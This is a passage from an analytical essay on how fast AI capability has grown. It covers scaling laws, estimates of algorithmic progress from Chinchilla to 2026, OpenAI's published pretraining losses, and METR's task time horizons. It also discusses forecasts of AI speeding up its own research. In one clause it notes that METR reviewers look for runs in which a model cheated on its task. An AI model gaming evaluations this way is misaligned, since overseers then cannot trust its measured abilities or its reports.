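This largely answers Wei's doubt, at least for mathematics and exam questions. An exact-match score that seems to jump from zero can be predicted from much smaller models. However, the test used models that already existed, and a forecast requires questions and worked solutions, so nobody can forecast an ability they have not thought to test.

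### From one skill to many

The evidence suggests that many, but not all, individual skills grow more smoothly than their scores do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of the research, concludes that better measures remove only some of the irregularity. The harder question for the July 2020 argument is whether many skills could become good enough at about the same time.

The same arithmetic applies to jobs as to four-digit answers. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI must get all of them right without supervision. At 80% reliability per step, it finishes the job 11% of the time. At 90% it finishes 35% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. An all-or-nothing score measures a real difference here, because an employer pays for the finished job. Smooth progress on each step could therefore make the AI worth using fairly suddenly.

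Whether this happens to many jobs at once depends on how much they have in common. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats scores on different benchmarks as correlated because they depend on shared underlying capabilities. If most jobs required the same capability that AI lacked, such as noticing and correcting one's own mistakes, an improvement in it could affect them all within a short time. If each job had a different obstacle, the jumps would be spread out and the economy as a whole would change gradually. The abilities in Wei and colleagues' table appeared over a 28,000-fold range of compute, which is evidence for gradual change. But they came from different models and methods, and most were measured on narrow tests rather than jobs.

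A skill could improve smoothly for years before it affects employment, or a small further gain could make it cheap and reliable enough for thousands of companies to adopt in the same year. Even an accurate forecast of a GSM8K score can't show which will happen, because the economic effect also depends on what the model costs to run, how often someone has to check its work and how quickly companies reorganise around it.

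## How much of the progress came from algorithms, from Chinchilla to 2026

Another part of the July 2020 argument was that minor improvements to algorithms would rapidly make models more capable. GPT-3 wasn't a test of this, because OpenAI had barely changed the design since GPT-2. Researchers have since changed almost every part of the training process, and several groups have tried to measure how much the changes helped.

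### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case from translation, where a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 network to reach the same performance.

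These factors correspond to much smaller changes in the loss. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency lowers the loss by only about 7% on the same compute budget.

In this research, "algorithm" covers the design of the network, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters after each error) and how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Some estimates also include the choice of training text, which makes a large difference to the results.

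### Chinchilla and what it implied about GPT-3

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text for the compute they used. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so each would increase about 3.2 times. Their results imply roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

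DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. It also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

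GPT-3 had seen fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the new rule, a model of its size should have trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, almost twelve times as many as it did. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows what this cost:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. For GPT-3 the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so the shortage of data added about four times as much loss as the shortage of parameters.

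With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The two errors would then be 0.09 and 0.18, and the total loss would fall from 2.00 to 1.96. Although this drop is small, OpenAI could have used this division to reach a loss of 2.00 with about 40% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.5. These figures are approximate, because the formula was fitted to different training text from GPT-3's. The gain agrees with the estimate by Ho and colleagues that Chinchilla's rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

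Chinchilla is the best example of what the July argument called a minor improvement. Developers with enough text could apply it by changing two numbers in their plans, but finding the right numbers took hundreds of training runs. A 2.5-fold gain equals about eight months of compute growth at the pace of the 2010s, when compute doubled every six months.

### Estimates from eleven years of models

Ho and colleagues estimated the combined effect of all such changes from 2012 to 2023. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one from newspapers, and used the 231 models for which they had enough information. Then they fitted a scaling law that includes the publication date:

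L = A / (N × e^(*g*(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(*h*(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates *g* and *h* measure how quickly methods get better at using parameters and data. A model from a later year counts as though it had more parameters and more text than it did. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(*g* + *h*) each year.

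The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. At the central rates, the methods of 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than those of 2014.

Compute grew even more, by about a millionfold over the same years. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40% to better methods. For the step from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, they attribute about 93% to scale and 7% to methods. Their data therefore support the part of the July claim about compute more strongly than the part about algorithms, at least for the period that led to GPT-3.

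They also checked whether algorithmic progress had suddenly accelerated, by comparing its rate before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

The 22,000-fold gain, however, is inferred from the fitted trend, and nobody has observed it directly. To do so, someone would have to train a 2014 network with the compute of a 2023 model, or reach the 2014 network's loss with a tiny fraction of its compute. The fit also has a serious weakness, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Compute grew as algorithms improved, and the newest methods were nearly always used in the largest models, so the data give little help in separating the two effects.

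A small error in the scaling exponent can greatly change the estimate of how much algorithms contributed. Suppose the best loss falls by 10% in a year while compute grows fourfold. If loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.05, the extra compute explains a fall of about 7%, and algorithms must have multiplied effective compute by 2.1 to explain the rest. If the power is 0.07, the extra compute explains a fall of more than 9%, and algorithms multiplied effective compute by only 1.1.

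Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this kind of bias might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Progress would still be fast, at roughly 2,000-fold over nine years, or a little over 2-fold a year.

### Testing changes one at a time

Researchers can avoid this problem by training old and new methods at the same scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for many of the changes made between 2012 and 2023. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

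Most individual changes had a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. Changes to the optimizer and to the method of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range helped most. Newer ways of representing token order helped a little. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each stage of training, made almost no difference.

The changes also saved less compute together than their separate gains implied. If two changes each independently halve the compute needed, together they give a gain of 4. Multiplying the gains from all the changes the researchers tested predicts a gain of 21.7 over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9. A likely reason is that some changes solve the same problem, so the second has less left to fix. Multiplying the gains announced in separate papers will therefore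 overestimate the total.

A gain of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Adding estimates from other research for better data, better tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters on each token, raises the total to about 76. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

The move from LSTMs to transformers is the larger of the two. Suppose that, once the irreducible loss is taken away, an old method's loss falls as *a* × C^(−*p*) and a new method's as *b* × C^(−*q*), where C is compute. If *q* is larger than *p*, the new method improves faster as compute grows, and its compute-equivalent gain is:

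gain = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*q*) × C^(1 − *p*/*q*)

With *p* = 0.08 and *q* = 0.10, for example, the gain grows as C^0.2, so the same invention gives about four times the gain when compute is a thousand times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. (The first figure matches the combined gain above only by coincidence.) They estimated that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017. By contrast, a transformer without the newer components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so the benefit of those components stayed about constant.

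Chinchilla's rule is the other change whose benefit grows with compute, because the old and new rules roughly agree for small models and differ more as compute increases. The table shows how the researchers reconstruct the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as a typical 2023 compute budget. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
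|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is about a sixth of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and is equivalent to a gain of 2.1 times a year. The researchers also estimate that Chinchilla's gain is less than tenfold across much of the range of compute that developers now use. The hundredfold saving that one reader of Lukas Finnveden's forecast estimated by eye therefore looks too high for this change alone.

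### How much the extrapolation can bear

The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. GPT-3 is about 6,000 times the size of the largest of these models. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 29-million-parameter model takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extended their curves to roughly 100,000 times that compute to get the figures in the table.

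A small error in either slope becomes a large one over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two main changes still supplied most of the total, but the total was less certain. There is also little research on how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might improve their performance at scale, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of only 7.2 for the transformer from their historical data, though with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

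The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. The result also makes it hard to give a single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design every year, each with more compute than the last. Their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, which implies no algorithmic progress. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because the company uses more compute.

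Part of what Ho and colleagues measured as better algorithms may therefore be the effect of more compute on an algorithm from 2017. A developer without much compute would have seen far less progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years.

### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data, which may have been the largest source of improvement for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's best public training methods with each year's best public datasets, from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The models had learned from different kinds of text, so their losses weren't comparable, and Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

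Data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and changes to the model improved it by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. The early dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets came from much larger collections of web pages, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

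Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the model itself mattered little. Larger training runs tend to fail in new ways, such as parameter updates growing out of control or chips running out of memory. Much of the work on model design made it possible to use more compute, and a comparison at a fixed, small amount of compute doesn't measure that benefit. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much.

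Still, their result agrees with the lesson of Codex, whose gains came from new training text rather than a better algorithm.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, cut the compute needed for training by changing many parts of the process together. Its model predicts text as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the strongest freely available base models (models that have had only the initial training on text). Training it took about one-fiftieth of the compute used for DeepSeek's model, or around half of that used for GPT-3, and cost about $500,000.

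The factor varies by subject. It is between 45 and 48 on private code and research papers, and 127 on worked mathematics problems. Magic chose its training text to favour programming and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport. The gain came from "tens of changes" to the design, the optimizer, the training objective and the data. Many tricks that improved tiny models did nothing for large ones, which is a reason to be cautious about any estimate from small experiments. Even so, this is strong evidence that better methods can get far more out of GPT-3's budget than OpenAI did in 2020.

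### The acceleration of 2026

Most of these estimates stop in 2023 or 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to its newest. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

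Most of the improvement came recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

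Under a scaling law, steady growth would produce the opposite. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a similar percentage each year, so each fall is smaller than the last. For the line to become steeper, OpenAI must have begun to raise its effective compute much faster, or something must be wrong with the measurement.

The measurement may be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. If each token holds more text, it is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is equally good. The change could have hidden some progress before 2026, but it came in 2024, so it can't explain a steep fall that started two years later. The philosopher Toby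 Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact, partly because the sample contains only code, which newer models train on more heavily.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 freely available models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and found that the three were strongly correlated. A focus on code therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though OpenAI's models might differ.

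The most convincing explanation came from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) on LessWrong, which argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model the company finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier models had used, so it could train several larger ones in quick succession. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this account.

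The change looks much less dramatic when the stall is included in the average. If OpenAI reached a loss of 0.76 around the autumn of 2026, its loss had fallen by about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, roughly a quarter of the rate since February. Anthropic's record also suggests that much of the break was specific to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its models had kept improving in the years when OpenAI's had not. The two companies measured their losses on different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

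OpenAI's record is hard to use for measuring algorithmic progress, mainly because it plots loss against the date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a compute-equivalent gain, because the fall in loss could come from new methods, a much larger compute budget, or both. Brockman's description suggests that research contributed, but not how much.

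Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in initial training, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. Such advances would test the July argument if OpenAI also published the compute used.

### Progress that the loss leaves out

Loss also doesn't measure the gains from methods that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. The most important of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, according to Lorica, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

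Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, by fitting their scores on the same index to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best freely available models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the yearly improvement (interval 35 to 75%) came from something other than better prediction of text. Some of this is extra compute rather than better algorithms, since reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question.

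The estimates by Ho and Gundlach therefore leave out a large part of recent algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models cost much more to run.

Capability can also improve while loss barely changes. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in two indexes of capability to match the break in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise test scores with little effect on loss. If that skill improved quickly while OpenAI's loss stalled, the indexes could have risen steadily throughout. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why a sevenfold change in one measure did not appear in another.

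### Which small changes had large effects

The July argument is strongest for Chinchilla and for better training data. Chinchilla's rule was simple to apply and gave a real gain immediately, but developers could get that gain only once. Better data gave larger gains, though they took more work on the text and less change to the algorithm.

Most changes to a network's components took little effort and had small effects, with a typical one saving less than half of the compute. A team that makes dozens of them can still get far ahead, as Magic did. This is closer to Robin Hanson's picture of many small improvements than to the idea that one minor change could transform a model.

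The transformer fits Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation of a few important insights, but it is hard to call it a minor improvement, and most of its value appeared only with large amounts of compute. This dependence on compute makes an abrupt jump from a clever small-scale experiment less likely. It also makes some jumps harder to foresee, because a method that barely helps a small model might greatly help a very large one. A company that went straight from a small test to its largest training run could be surprised by a benefit it would have seen grow if it had increased its compute gradually.

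## How fast capability has grown since GPT-4

The people who argued about GPT-3 in 2020 had eight models and a few demonstrations as evidence. We now have several years of results from much larger models, and the testing nonprofit METR has a measure of progress that covers all of them. The results show that capability has grown very fast, but much of that growth came from changes other than larger training runs.

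### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and reasoning models

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, up from GPT-3's 43.9%. It solved 67% of the problems on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 28.8% for Codex.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, estimated that it used roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems in a recent AIME mathematics competition, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 9.3%. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, solved 87.3%. Since GPT-4.5 also cost customers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, many of them concluded that the returns to larger models were weakening.

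GPT-4.5 is only weak evidence of that. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so nobody should have expected a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took nearly two tenfold increases in compute as well as better methods. GPT-4.5 looked poor mainly because reasoning models had improved in a way that needed less compute. GPT-4.5 does count against the strongest version of the July 2020 argument, that each increase in compute brings a dramatic gain in ability.

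Companies then put much more of their compute into reinforcement learning, especially on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They also put much more of it into letting models reason for longer before answering. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a commentary on METR's measurements, links the faster progress of recent years to these reasoning models.

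### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, using tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours. Most of the tasks involved software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR times a task by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses an expert's estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

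METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

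The horizon measures difficulty, and a model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

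### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on harder tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

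Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 110 days by November 2026.

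The table is roughly consistent with this. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, which over about 20 months is one every four months. The horizon only slightly more than doubled in the nine months between the last two rows, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR measured them on different sets of tasks and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Ajeya Cotra has written about how hard this was to forecast. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6 came out, she raised it to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). November's 27 hours is much closer to her January guess. But the new tasks are harder, so 27 hours on them may represent more ability than 27 hours on the old ones, and the result doesn't show that her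 first guess was right.

### Software tasks and messier work

The most common objection is that METR tests mostly software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including mathematics, self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) added that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make coffee in the real world only at the level of a two-minute task.

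METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to score them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already reported that models did worse on messier tasks, but found that scores on these were improving at a similar rate to scores on the tidier ones. METR also accepts that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

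The November update included some work that needs judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. These two ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

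The most serious challenge comes from AI companies' data about their internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

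Part of this gap comes from extrapolating beyond what METR measured. If the best model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is a little under 7 hours. That is still more than 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another part may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which could make its 80% horizon very short. But if the share of impossible tasks stayed the same, it would explain a short horizon better than it would explain slow growth. Naam's evidence on growth shows that METR's rate may not apply to everyday research, but it covers too few months to give a reliable alternative.

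### Measuring the longest tasks

METR's measurements are least reliable at the task lengths the best models have reached. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had actual human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on that set. The same problem had arisen earlier with shorter tasks. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR for having only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

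The horizons also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how METR estimates the time people need for each task. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task may look shorter than it is if the slower people gave up. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally changes the level of the trend but not its slope.

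That check used the same tasks throughout, and changing the tasks can matter more. METR (2026) reports that when it expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR was right to add harder tasks, because it had too few long ones, but each new set makes the older results less comparable.

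A deeper problem with using hours as the unit is that they may not track difficulty consistently. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it. If Fithian is right, the horizon overstates how much models improved between those two models, and the later speed-up in ability was larger than the doubling times suggest.

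### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because it uses real jobs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

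Odds measure this gain in ability better than the sixteenfold rise in the score, since the score could not rise sixteenfold again. The odds rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a factor of 27. In METR's formula with β equal to 1, the odds of success on a given task are *h*/*t*, so 27-fold better odds correspond to a 27-fold longer horizon. A doubling every 3.6 months would lengthen the horizon about 12-fold over the same 13 months.

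This rough comparison suggests that capability in paid work, much of it visual and hard to check automatically, grew at least as fast as in METR's software tasks. But the result depends on the model chosen. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, the odds had improved only tenfold.

### Crediting the growth to compute or to methods

A doubling time can't show how much capability a given increase in compute brings without further assumptions. Doubling every 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, so the horizon grows about tenfold a year. Suppose that it follows a simple rule:

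horizon = constant × E^*s*

E is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms. The exponent *s* is the return to effective compute. If E grows by a factor *g* each year, then

*s* = ln 10 / ln *g*

Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this growth in compute explains all of the growth in the horizon, *s* is ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.43, and a tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon 27 times as long.

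Algorithms also improved, by an estimated twofold a year (roughly) according to Gundlach and colleagues and 2.7-fold according to Ho and colleagues. At the lower rate, effective compute grows tenfold a year and *s* falls to 1, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon only ten times longer.

Neither estimate includes reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Ivanov found that about half of the yearly improvement in freely available models came from something other than better prediction of text. If the same share applies to the horizon, effective compute explains growth by a factor of only √10 a year, and *s* is 0.5.

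| What gets the credit | *s* | Effect of ten times the compute on the horizon | Yearly growth if compute grew only 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 1.43 | 27-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Compute, and algorithms improving 2-fold a year | 1.00 | 10-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Compute, and algorithms improving 2.7-fold a year | 0.88 | 7.7-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Compute, algorithms improving 2-fold, and reasoning methods for half the growth | 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 7.1-fold |

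All four rows fit the same tenfold yearly growth, but they have different implications for the July argument. Compute looks enormously powerful under the first row and useful but unremarkable under the last. The last column gives a way to test them. If companies ran short of chips or money and compute growth fell by half, to 2.5-fold a year, the horizon would double every 6.3 months under the first row and every 4.3 months under the last. OpenAI's stall in pretraining was a partial test of this kind. METR's horizons kept rising through it, which favours the lower rows.

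The calculation treats the causes as separate, but they interact. Some algorithms help more at larger scale, and companies need a lot of compute to discover new ones. AI also does a growing share of the research. In October 2026 METR studied Anthropic from the inside and found capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence METR found most informative.

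If METR is right, part of the recent growth comes from the self-improvement that Eliezer Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

### Steep growth and abrupt growth

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, showed in January 2023 how growth could be very fast without a sudden jump. His model predicts about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. AI far beyond human ability would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

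In Davidson's model, AI speeds up research on AI, but the tasks it can't do hold it back. A simplified version uses a standard formula from economics:

output = [*a* × K^ρ + (1 − *a*) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the amount of AI work, L is the amount of human work, *a* is the weight of the tasks that AI can do, and ρ, which Davidson sets to −0.5, determines how much the remaining tasks limit output. If human work stays at 1 and AI work becomes practically unlimited, output approaches 1 / (1 − *a*)². When AI can do half of the work by weight, output can rise at most fourfold. At 90% the limit is 100-fold, and at 99% it is 10,000-fold. The limit rises smoothly, but very steeply as AI becomes able to do the last few tasks.

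Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead expect a break in the relationship between compute and capability. For example, someone might find an approach that works far better than current networks, and forecasts based on compute would then stop applying.

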